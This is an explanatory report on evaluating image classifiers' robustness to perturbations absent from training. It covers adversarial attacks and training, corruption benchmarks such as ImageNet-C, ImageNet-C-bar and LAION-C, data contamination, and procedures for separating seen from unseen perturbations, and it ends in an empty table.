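# Measuring the robustness of machine learning models to perturbations not seen in training

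## What the evaluation measures and the terms it uses

Robustness, in machine learning, is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, because changes too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier fail. The usual remedy is to train the classifier on altered images, which helps against the alterations used in training but much less reliably against others. Developers can rarely predict every alteration a deployed system will meet. For example, online advertisers perturb pixels in their ads to evade ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads. Researchers therefore want to measure robustness to unseen perturbations, meaning kinds of alteration that nobody used to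 train, tune or select the model.

Such measurements can easily mislead if they cover only small perturbations. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, to withstand changes to pixel values whose combined size was capped (an "L2 attack"). They then warped the test images, as though stretching each picture on a rubber sheet, and chose each warp to fool the network. The network held up well against small warps but not against larger ones. Testing only small warps would therefore have wrongly suggested that training against pixel changes also protects against warping.

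That experiment comes from the 2020 version of the paper. By 2023 a larger team had rewritten it with different attacks and a different score. The later version, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), keeps the original title and the year of first posting. Readers need to know which version a number comes from to interpret it.

### From photograph to prediction

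A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. The network turns these into one raw score per category, and a final step called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. The category with the highest probability is the prediction. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images for which the prediction matches the correct label.

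Training and attacking both rely on a second quantity, the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Because the loss changes smoothly, rather than jumping from right to wrong as accuracy does, an attacker can increase it step by step to move the network towards an error.

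The basic measure is still accuracy with and without perturbation. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) uses these two accuracies for classifiers built on CLIP and DINOv2, two large pretrained vision networks.

### Corruptions and attacks

A perturbation is a change to an input that a person would judge to leave its correct label unchanged. Perturbations come from either corruptions or attacks. A corruption, such as blur or sensor noise, follows a fixed rule or a random draw and does not depend on the model. An attack searches for the perturbation most likely to make a particular model err. Some papers use "perturbation" more narrowly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies it only to subtle changes, and tests whether the model's prediction stays the same under them, right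 or wrong.

Corruptions therefore measure average-case performance and attacks measure worst-case performance. In simplified notation, Hendrycks and Dietterich define the two as

$$\underset{c}{\text{average}}\ \Pr[f(c(x))=y] \quad\text{and}\quad \underset{\|\delta\|<b}{\text{minimum}}\ \Pr[f(x+\delta)=y].$$

The left-hand formula measures how often the classifier f still gives the correct label y for the image x under a corruption c, where corruptions are drawn about as often as they occur in the world. The right-hand formula gives the accuracy under the added change δ, of size less than b, that lowers accuracy the most. As written, it applies a single δ to every image, but attacks in practice choose a new δ for each image, which is a harder test.

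Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that random noise fools a network only a small fraction of the time, while a computed change of similar size does so routinely. They start their explanation with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up, whereas random moves mostly cancel. For 150,528 inputs with weights of equal size, the aligned change shifts the output about 388 times as far as a typical random one, since 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528. Deep networks are not linear, but many are piecewise linear, so the same arithmetic plausibly accounts for much of their weakness.

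Kaufmann and colleagues tested both cases with the same eight visual effects, first with random settings and then with settings optimised against each model. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% on the random versions and 1.6% on the optimised ones. A ResNet-50 trained on L2 attacks scored 43.2% and 13.9%. The models' ranking reversed, so a corruption test cannot substitute for an attack test.

### How large a perturbation is

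An attack needs a limit on how much it can change an image, or it could replace the image entirely. This limit is the distortion size, written ε. For attacks on pixel values, the change is commonly measured with the L1, L2 or L∞ norm. Suppose an image has three grey pixels with values 100, 150 and 200, and an attacker changes them to 103, 146 and 200, so the changes are 3, −4 and 0. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, which is 7. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 5. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change, which is 4.

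- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change: 4.

The same ε permits very different changes under each norm. With ε = 4, an L∞ attacker may change each of the three pixels by up to 4, while an L1 attacker has a total of 4 to share among them. The scales differ widely on full-size images, where the largest sizes in the 2020 text's tests are 32 for L∞, 4,800 for L2 and 612,000 for L1. The network in the opening example had trained against L2 changes of up to 9,600, which is about 25 steps out of 255 on each value if spread evenly. The 2023 text puts pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so its L∞ limit of 8/255 is 8 on the older scale and its L2 limit of 5 is 1,275.

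OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) gives an example of an image altered by an L∞ change of 32. A human can still classify the image, but a standard network confidently misclassifies it.

Pixel norms measure other kinds of change poorly. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values by the full 255, though the picture looks the same. The elastic attack therefore has its own limit. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes how the attack attaches a small arrow to each pixel position, smooths the arrows so that neighbours move together, and takes each pixel's new colour from where its arrow points. Here ε caps the horizontal and vertical length of each arrow before smoothing, so it is measured in pixels of displacement. The 2020 text tests values of ε from 0.25 to 16.

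Kaufmann and colleagues define each attack as a function A that takes an image x and some adjustable settings δ and produces the altered image A(x, δ). They limit the settings, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, in either the L2 or the L∞ norm. A "non-Lp attack" can therefore have an L∞ limit, since the norm applies to the settings rather than to the changes in the pixels.

### Searching for the worst case, and training on it

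The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Against an L∞ limit it runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, usually with a small random change.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction that would raise the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit (the "projection").
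5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

The 2020 text uses targeted attacks. For each image, the procedure picks a wrong category at random and lowers the loss for that category, whereas the version above raises the loss for the right one. For attacks such as the elastic warp, PGD adjusts the arrows or other settings instead of the pixels.

PGD finds a bad perturbation but does not prove that it is the worst one. The evidence that it comes close is experimental. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested L∞ changes to small images. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and ended at very similar losses nearly every time. In their transfer study, Kang and colleagues used extra steps for the elastic attack but were still not confident that they had fully solved the search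 problem.

Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop.

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image, using the network as it currently stands.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new attacks because the network has changed.

Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

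$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the change δ, from an allowed set S, that makes the loss L largest. The outer part finds the weights θ that keep this largest loss small on average. If training succeeded completely, no change in S could fool the network. In practice, their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Training also guarantees nothing about changes outside S, so a network trained on L∞ changes has to be tested on warping or snow to find out whether it withstands them.

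### The quantity to estimate

In the 2023 text, Kaufmann and colleagues define the unforeseen robustness of a classifier as follows (with the symbols slightly simplified):

$$\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{z\in S_A(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(z)=y\}\Big].$$

- $(x,y)$ is an image and its correct label, drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of images of interest.
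- $A$ is an attack, drawn from $\mathcal{A}$, a distribution over the attacks that the model may face.
- $S_A(x)$ is the set of all images that attack $A$ may make out of $x$ within its distortion size, and $z$ is one of them.
- $f(z)$ is the classifier's prediction for that image.
- $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- $\min$ takes the lowest value over the set, so an image counts as 1 only if nothing the attack may do to it causes an error.
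- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, taken first over images and then over attacks.

The measure takes the worst case within each attack and the average across attacks. Suppose there are four test images and two equally likely attacks, a warp that can fool the model on one image and a snow effect that can fool it on three. The accuracies are 75% and 25%, so the robustness is 50%. An adversary who could choose between warp and snow for each image would reduce accuracy to 25% or lower. Whether the average is the right summary depends on whether the user expects the attack to be picked at random or chosen by an adversary for each image.

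In practice the minimum can't be computed exactly, so PGD is used to approximate it. If the search misses a successful perturbation, the evaluation counts the image as safe, so search errors can only raise the measured accuracy.

The "unforeseen" part of the evaluation comes from the rules that Kaufmann and colleagues set around the formula, which itself says nothing about training. Defenders may not use any attack from the test distribution. They must also let attacks compute gradients, because earlier defences that hid the gradients proved ineffective. Attackers have full access to the model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends this kind of withholding. It acknowledges that access to the harder test data would undoubtedly have raised its classifiers' accuracy, but argues that removing that access is the most natural way to measure robustness. Its experiments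 withheld more severe levels of disturbances such as snow on traffic signs, which is a less strict test than withholding a whole type of disturbance.

### The datasets

This report refers repeatedly to three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, and its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so experiments on it take little computing time. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 categories and much larger images. ImageNet-100 keeps every tenth ImageNet category. Kang and colleagues used it because adversarial training on large images takes so much computing time. Both versions of their paper call the benchmark ImageNet-UA, but the 2020 version uses ImageNet-100 and the 2023 version uses full ImageNet.

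The difference affects accuracy even on unperturbed images. A ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.1% on ImageNet. It reaches 86.7% when trained on the 100 categories alone, and 94.2% when trained on all 1,000 and then restricted to choosing among the 100.

For corruptions, the standard collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 corruption types to ImageNet's validation images.

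| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these versions and provide one extra corruption type per group for further experiments. Several of the corruption names are also used for attacks, but with different meanings. For example, ImageNet-C adds snow at random, while the Snow attack adjusts the flakes to fool the model. In the 2020 text, the adjusted flakes are fainter than the random ones but harm the model's performance more.

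### Two meanings of "baseline"

The literature uses "baseline" in two senses. When Kang and colleagues recommend L2 adversarial training as a baseline, they mean a standard method that a new method should beat. When Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", they mean a number to divide by. Their score, mCE, divides a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a 2012 image network that is not used here as a method to beat. UAR, the score in the 2020 text, divides by the accuracy of models trained on the attack being tested. "Reference score" is a better name for such a divisor. A weak baseline can make a new method look like an advance when it is not, whereas changing the reference score changes the scale and, when several perturbations are averaged, how much each one counts.

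### The evaluator's decisions

OpenAI describes a three-step method: test on diverse attacks unlike those in training, use a wide range of distortion sizes, and compare the results with those of models trained on each attack. A complete evaluation involves a few more choices.

1. Decide which perturbations count as unseen, given everything that went into training, tuning and selecting the model.
2. Choose the perturbations to test on, and whether to draw them at random or optimise them against the model.
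3. Set the distortion sizes, and the reference scores if the results need a common scale.
4. Decide how to combine results across perturbations and sizes.
5. Check that each attack searches hard enough for its accuracy figure to be believable.
6. Run standard training methods as baselines.
7. Decide what to hold equal when comparing a new training method with them, such as architecture, training data and computing time.

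## Deciding which perturbations count as unseen

Whether a perturbation is unseen depends on the history of the model under test. Snow is unseen for a network whose developers used only clear photographs. It has been seen if they added artificial snow to the training images, compared candidate networks on snowy pictures, or started from a network pretrained on web photographs, some of which showed snow. A list of training perturbations would show only the first of these exposures, so an evaluator needs a way to track the others.

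### Knowledge sets

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests CIFAR-10 classifiers against many attacks, defines two sets of attacks. The set K contains the attacks that may occur at test time. The knowledge set, K_learner, contains the attacks that developers may use information about when training or choosing a model, so even an attack used only to pick the best of five trained networks belongs to it.

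| Setting | Relation between the sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | K and K_learner are the same | Developers train on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks and test on those three |
| Partial knowledge | The sets differ but overlap | Developers know some Lp attacks; the attacker may use any change that leaves a person's reading of the image intact |
| No knowledge | The sets have nothing in common | Developers prepare for imperceptible changes; the attacker covers part of the image with a visible patch |

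Dai and colleagues classify unforeseen attacks as a case of partial knowledge, because an attacker who invents a new attack can still use the old ones. This is realistic for security, but it means that a score over all of K mixes seen and unseen attacks. Robustness to unseen perturbations concerns only the attacks in K that are outside K_learner.

Their leaderboard lists the share of test conditions that count as seen for each network. It covers nine attack types at twenty strengths each, plus clean images, for a total of 181 conditions. One leading network, trained on L2 attacks of size up to 0.5, has a seen share of 2.76%, or 5 conditions (four L2 strengths and the clean images). Another, trained on attacks bounded by LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features to match human perception, has a seen share of 11.6%, or 21 conditions. Most of each score therefore comes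 from conditions outside the knowledge set. But this count is generous because it treats the other sixteen L2 strengths as unseen by the first network, even though that network was trained on L2 attacks.

### The same type at another strength

In the formal definition each attack includes its size limit, so an L2 attack of size 0.51 is a different attack from one of size 0.50. Nobody would call the first a surprise to a model trained on the second. Dai and colleagues use this very pair as an example, and ask for something else in such cases: accuracy should not change sharply between attacks of similar difficulty. They measure this with a stability constant,

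$$L_\alpha(h)=\max_{P_1,P_2}\ \frac{|\text{acc}(h,P_1)-\text{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}.$$

Here P₁ is an attack in the knowledge set, P₂ is a different attack in the test set, acc(h, P) is the accuracy of model h under attack P, and s(P) is the attack's strength. The maximum is over pairs whose strengths differ by at most α. To compare strengths across attack types, the leaderboard defines s(P) as the error of a small network trained on P. If two attacks have strengths of 40% and 42%, and accuracy falls from 60% under the first to 50% under the second, the ratio is 5. A lower constant is better. Because the constant is a maximum, one pair of attacks with almost equal strengths can determine it.

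Testing a known perturbation type at strengths beyond the training range is useful because real disturbances can exceed that range. However, such a test measures extrapolation within a known type, and researchers should label the result as extrapolation.

### Augmentations that resemble a test corruption

Developers commonly apply random changes to training images, such as crops, rotations or colour shifts, so that the network learns to ignore them. This practice, called data augmentation, makes it harder to decide which test perturbations are unseen. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to avoid training on ImageNet-C's corruptions, or at least to disclose it, but permit other distortions such as uniform noise. Uniform noise and ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise come from different formulas, but both cover a picture in random speckle. A rule that excludes perturbations by name can therefore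 still allow training on ones that closely resemble the test corruptions.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed the effect with a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained networks on different augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and tested them all on motion blur. Networks trained with geometric changes did much better than a network trained on clean images, while those trained with colour changes did no better. The geometric changes helped because the training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur.

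To measure such resemblance, they needed a distance between transformations rather than between images. They took a network trained with only the default augmentation and read off its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its category scores. For a transformation t they calculated

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],$$

where f̂(x) is the hidden layer's output for image x. This is the average shift that the transformation causes in the network's features. Two transformations are similar if they shift the features in similar ways, whatever their code looks like.

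An augmentation scheme produces a whole range of transformations, and the obvious next step would be to compare its average with the average of a corruption. Mintun and colleagues found that this fails. They trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise shrank, the distance between the averages grew steadily, yet the test error stayed low until the share was almost zero. A few relevant examples were enough. They therefore used the minimal sample distance, which finds the single closest augmentation:

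$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

The set 𝔸 contains 100,000 sampled augmentations, and the second term is the average feature shift over samples of one corruption.

They then built 512 augmentation schemes, one for each combination of nine simple transformations, trained a network on each, and compared distance with error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR version of ImageNet-C, and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. It was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35), so a large distance is poor evidence that those corruptions are unseen.

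A second experiment makes it less likely that the correlation only reflects some general quality of the better schemes. It used AugMix, an augmentation method that chains and overlays simple transformations. Training on only about 100 of AugMix's transformations, chosen for closeness to the test corruptions, slightly beat training on the full method. Choosing the most distant ones instead lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

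#### ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains part of the success on ImageNet-C, the same methods should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built a set of such corruptions, ImageNet-C̄ (written here as ImageNet-C-bar).

1. They wrote 30 new corruptions, adapted from common image filters and noise patterns, at ten severities each.
2. They assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions, each with an average error within one percentage point of ImageNet-C's for a network with default augmentation.
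3. For each candidate set, they measured how far each corruption lay from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C.
4. They ranked the corruptions by their average contribution to that distance and kept the top ten.

The ten corruptions include plasma noise, concentric sine waves, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, sparkles, and refraction like that seen through water. Without the difficulty matching in step 2, the search would have tended to select the most destructive corruptions. The researchers also settled on the procedure before checking how any of the augmentation methods performed.

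The table gives the errors of a ResNet-50 in percent. The last column shows each method's improvement over the default network in percentage points, first on ImageNet-C and then on the new set.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of simple changes) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1, then 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photos repainted in other styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7, then 1.9 |
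| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| ANT (noise learned to fool the network) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3, then 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (changes inside an image-processing network) | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5, then 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1, then 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are nearly tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its improvement and overtakes ANT, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its improvement and falls behind AutoAugment. The top methods still rank at the top, so the old benchmark was measuring a real improvement in robustness but exaggerated its size.

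Five other networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, which supports resemblance as the cause rather than the new set being harder. Stylized-ImageNet fits this explanation less well, because it looks unlike any of the corruptions and still did worse on the new set. This may be because it mainly helps with fine-grained texture, and the new set has fewer corruptions of that kind.

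The new ranking is itself fragile, because one held-out set is a small sample of the perturbations a model might meet. The ten corruptions include blue-noise speckle even though it resembles ImageNet-C's impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a failure of their measure. Without that corruption and the checkerboard, AutoAugment has an error of 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, against 57.4% for the default network. Those two corruptions therefore account for almost all of AutoAugment's advantage over the default network.

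### Tuning and selection on the test perturbations

Test perturbations can influence a model even if it was never trained on them. Developers try several learning rates, loss weights or stopping points, and if they keep the version that does best on the test perturbations, they have used the test to choose the model. Suppose ten settings are equally good and their measured accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is, and many published improvements are not much larger than that.

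*BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025), a method for passing robustness from one network to another, shows how hard it is to rule out indirect exposure to corruptions. A small "teacher" network learns to withstand corruptions. A "student" network then trains on clean images from a different dataset while imitating how the teacher's features arrange each batch of images. The student never trains on a corrupted image, but corruptions have shaped its features through the teacher, so the teacher's training set belongs in the student's knowledge set.

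Pogoncheff and Beyeler stopped training according to clean validation images, which is good practice. For methods with extra settings, they tried a range of values and reported the best performance. If "best" means best on the held-out corruptions, the reported accuracies are somewhat too high for both their method and its rivals. They also chose which layer of the network to imitate partly by measuring how useful its features remained on images with ImageNet-C corruptions, but they didn't list which corruptions they used. The effect of this choice is probably small, since neighbouring layers gave similar results. But small effects can matter when scores are close. With a ResNet-18 student moving from CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, their method scored 24.49% and the strongest rival 24.48%.

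Reference scores can have the same problem. MultiRobustBench calculates its competitiveness ratio using networks from the training epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. This raises the ratio's divisor, so if anything it makes the defences look slightly worse.

Hendrycks and Dietterich intended ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (as from rain or mud on a lens) and saturation. Mintun and colleagues point out that these are too similar to the main fifteen to work as an independent check. They propose treating augmentations as a training set, with separate validation and test sets made of corruptions that do not resemble one another. These sets are tiny by machine learning standards, and it is easy to fit a method to fifteen corruption types.

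### Pretraining data that already contains the perturbation

Researchers who train a network on ImageNet know roughly what it has seen. This is much harder to know for CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions collected from the web. Open versions of CLIP learn from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million such pairs. Because these pictures come from the web, some are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed.

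The best evidence on how much this exposure helps concerns changes in style rather than corruption. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R test whether a classifier recognises objects in sketches, paintings and other renditions. Networks trained on ImageNet do badly on these tests, but CLIP does well. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether CLIP does well only because its training data contained the test images or similar ones. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

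They then retrained CLIP on a collection of about 200 million image-text pairs, after deleting the 8.3 million pictures that were more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet picture was. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, whereas ImageNet-trained networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14%. Close copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

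Deleting close copies of the test pictures still leaves other sketches in the training data. A network trained on sketches of cats and horses has already seen the style when it is tested on a sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, call this domain contamination, and distinguish it from sample contamination, where the test pictures themselves are duplicated in the training data. They hand-labelled 19,000 web pictures, trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions such as sketches, and applied it to the whole collection. At least 7.9% of the collection, or 16 million pictures, were renditions. The share was still at least 6.4% in the version with close copies removed.

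When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They concluded that much of CLIP's apparent generalisation came from training on the test domain. The two experiments are compatible, because removing near-copies tests for memorisation, and only removing the whole family tests whether the model can handle a new kind of input.

### LAION-C

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six test corruptions so artificial that web pictures should rarely contain them, rather than removing familiar corruptions from the training data. Each has five severity levels.

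- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different photograph of matching average colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars, from 150 at the lowest level to 1,000 at the highest.
- Stickers scatters small patches of other photographs over it, from 100 to 1,200.
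- Luminance Checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 by 14 grid.

The underlying pictures come from 285 categories in ImageNet's validation set, merged into 16 broad ones such as dog, boat and chair. The 273 pictures in each broad category yield about 131,000 test images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, as well as two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they tested on a subset of 48,000 images.

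#### Are the distortions new to the models?

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is.

The LAION-C paper first searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C is no longer unseen for web-trained models, but it does not establish that LAION-C is unseen. That would require an equally thorough search that found no photographic mosaics or glitch art, both of which are established styles.

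Next they compared difficulty. The stronger models' scores have levelled off on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but are lower and more spread out on LAION-C. Li and colleagues treat difficulty as a proxy for novelty, while acknowledging that a high score could also mean that a model generalises well. Difficulty is weak evidence of novelty, because a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys information. At the highest levels, Geometric Shapes and Stickers hide more than 90% of the object. A new distortion can also be easy. One CLIP-based network scored 98.6% on the Luminance Checkerboard, which the difficulty test would therefore class as familiar. Defining unseen perturbations by low accuracy would also make it impossible to show that a model is robust to one.

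The last test is a distance between collections of images, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID. A network turns every image into a list of features, and the distance compares the two collections' average features μ and the covariances Σ, which record how the features vary together:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

With features from a CLIP network, LAION-C is at a distance of about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C is at about 40. This distance is a more direct measure than difficulty, but it compares whole collections, which can be misleading, as Mintun and colleagues' experiment with impulse noise showed. If 1% of LAION-400M were mosaics, the collection's average would hardly change, yet the model would have trained on four million mosaics, about three times the number of pictures in ImageNet's training set. A better measure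 would be how close the nearest training pictures are to the test pictures, and how many are that close. Stronger distortions may also increase the distance by themselves, and Li and colleagues did not match the two benchmarks for difficulty, as Mintun and colleagues did for ImageNet-C-bar.

The evidence makes it likely that LAION-C's distortions are rarer in web data than blur or compression, but does not show that they are absent.

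#### Can anyone solve it?

A robustness test needs images that still contain enough information for the right answer. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) an existing network on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied. The table compares that network's accuracy, in percent, before and after fine-tuning with that of the best human participant and the best of 18 individually listed models on each distortion.

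| Distortion | Before | After | Best human | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

Accuracy on Mosaic rose from 45.2% to 80.6% after fine-tuning, which means that the images contained useful information that the original network had not learned to use. This rise is arguably better evidence of novelty than the low starting score, because a network that already classified mosaics well should have had less to gain. Running the same experiment on ImageNet-C would show how much better this evidence is. The figures for Stickers and Geometric Shapes need more caution because they do not match the averages of the paper's results by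 level. For Stickers before fine-tuning, the five levels average 45.4%, but the overall figure is given as 24.6%.

People may also fail to recognise distorted pictures that a network can learn to classify. Li and colleagues expect that the fine-tuned network relies on cues that people would not use, and the human results are consistent with this. They recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. Each of the other 19 classified 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the participant then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The practice rounds used other distortions, so the test distortions were new to the participants too.

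Participants scored 47.0% on average. The best human scores on each of the six distortions averaged 55.2%. Those scores came from different people, because each participant saw two sets of five blocks, with one distortion per set. The best model, a large network called EVA-G, scored 67.5%, while GPT-4o scored 54.1% and a ResNet-50 scored 19.9%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or exceed the best human observers on unfamiliar distortions. However, on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, people and the best models score within five points of each other. The models' lead comes from the other three distortions, and in two of those the object is mostly covered, so a model can answer correctly by using what remains of the background. The models and the participants also tended to make mistakes on different pictures, so a model that outscores people may still be solving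 the task quite differently.

The choice between the two benchmarks moderately affects how models rank. Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C have a Kendall's τ of 0.66, so the order of roughly one pair of models in six differs between them.

### Single corruptions or whole families

Evaluators who build their own split have to decide how much to hold out. Pogoncheff and Beyeler report training teacher models on 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and testing student models on the four additional ones. Each held-out corruption is similar to some used in training. For example, training included three other kinds of noise besides the held-out speckle noise, and four other blurs besides the held-out Gaussian blur. On average, their method raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points when moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, counting clean and corrupted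 images together. This is evidence of robustness to new corruptions of familiar kinds, but it doesn't show what would happen with a kind of change unlike any in training.

Both questions are legitimate. The makers of a car camera can safely assume that it will encounter new varieties of blur, so the narrower split is informative for them. Training on one member of a family also doesn't guarantee robustness to the rest. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough for other types. But testing a claim about unforeseen perturbations requires the wider split, which keeps a whole family out of training.

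Family names are an unreliable guide to which perturbations are unseen. ImageNet-C groups glass blur with the other blurs, but it works by shuffling nearby pixels, and in Mintun and colleagues' measurements it behaved more like noise. An evaluator who trained on noise and held out "blur" would therefore be testing partly on a perturbation similar to those in training. Separating seen from unseen is even harder for pretrained models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ask whether a family of sketches should include tattoos, or small drawings on objects in photographs. The later study settled such questions with a written labelling guide based on texture and discarded doubtful pictures, which left only 28% of the collection as natural images.

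### A rule for drawing the line

The following procedure guards against each of these leaks.

1. List everything that shaped the model: training perturbations with their strengths, augmentations, pretraining data, and the same for any teacher network or pretrained component.
2. Group the candidate perturbations by what they do to an image, using a feature distance where possible and visual inspection where not. Hold out at least one whole group, and preferably several, since a single set can give an accidental ranking.
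3. Tune on clean validation images and on a separate group that resembles neither the test group nor its neighbours. ImageNet-C's four additional corruptions do not meet this condition for a test on ImageNet-C. For attacks, the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA leaves eleven aside for tuning.
4. Fix every setting, including the stopping point, before running the test perturbations.
5. For a web-trained model, search the pretraining data for the nearest examples of each test perturbation and estimate how many there are. If the data are not public, add newly designed distortions and describe the model's exposure as unknown.

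The published result should include the list from step 1, the perturbations used for tuning, the number of settings tried and the rule for choosing among them. It should name each perturbation exactly. The BIRD paper lists brightness twice among its fifteen training corruptions and omits elastic stretching, presumably by mistake, so a reader cannot tell whether the teachers trained on stretched images. The result also needs a label that fits the evidence.

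| What the developers used | What the test measures |
|---|---|
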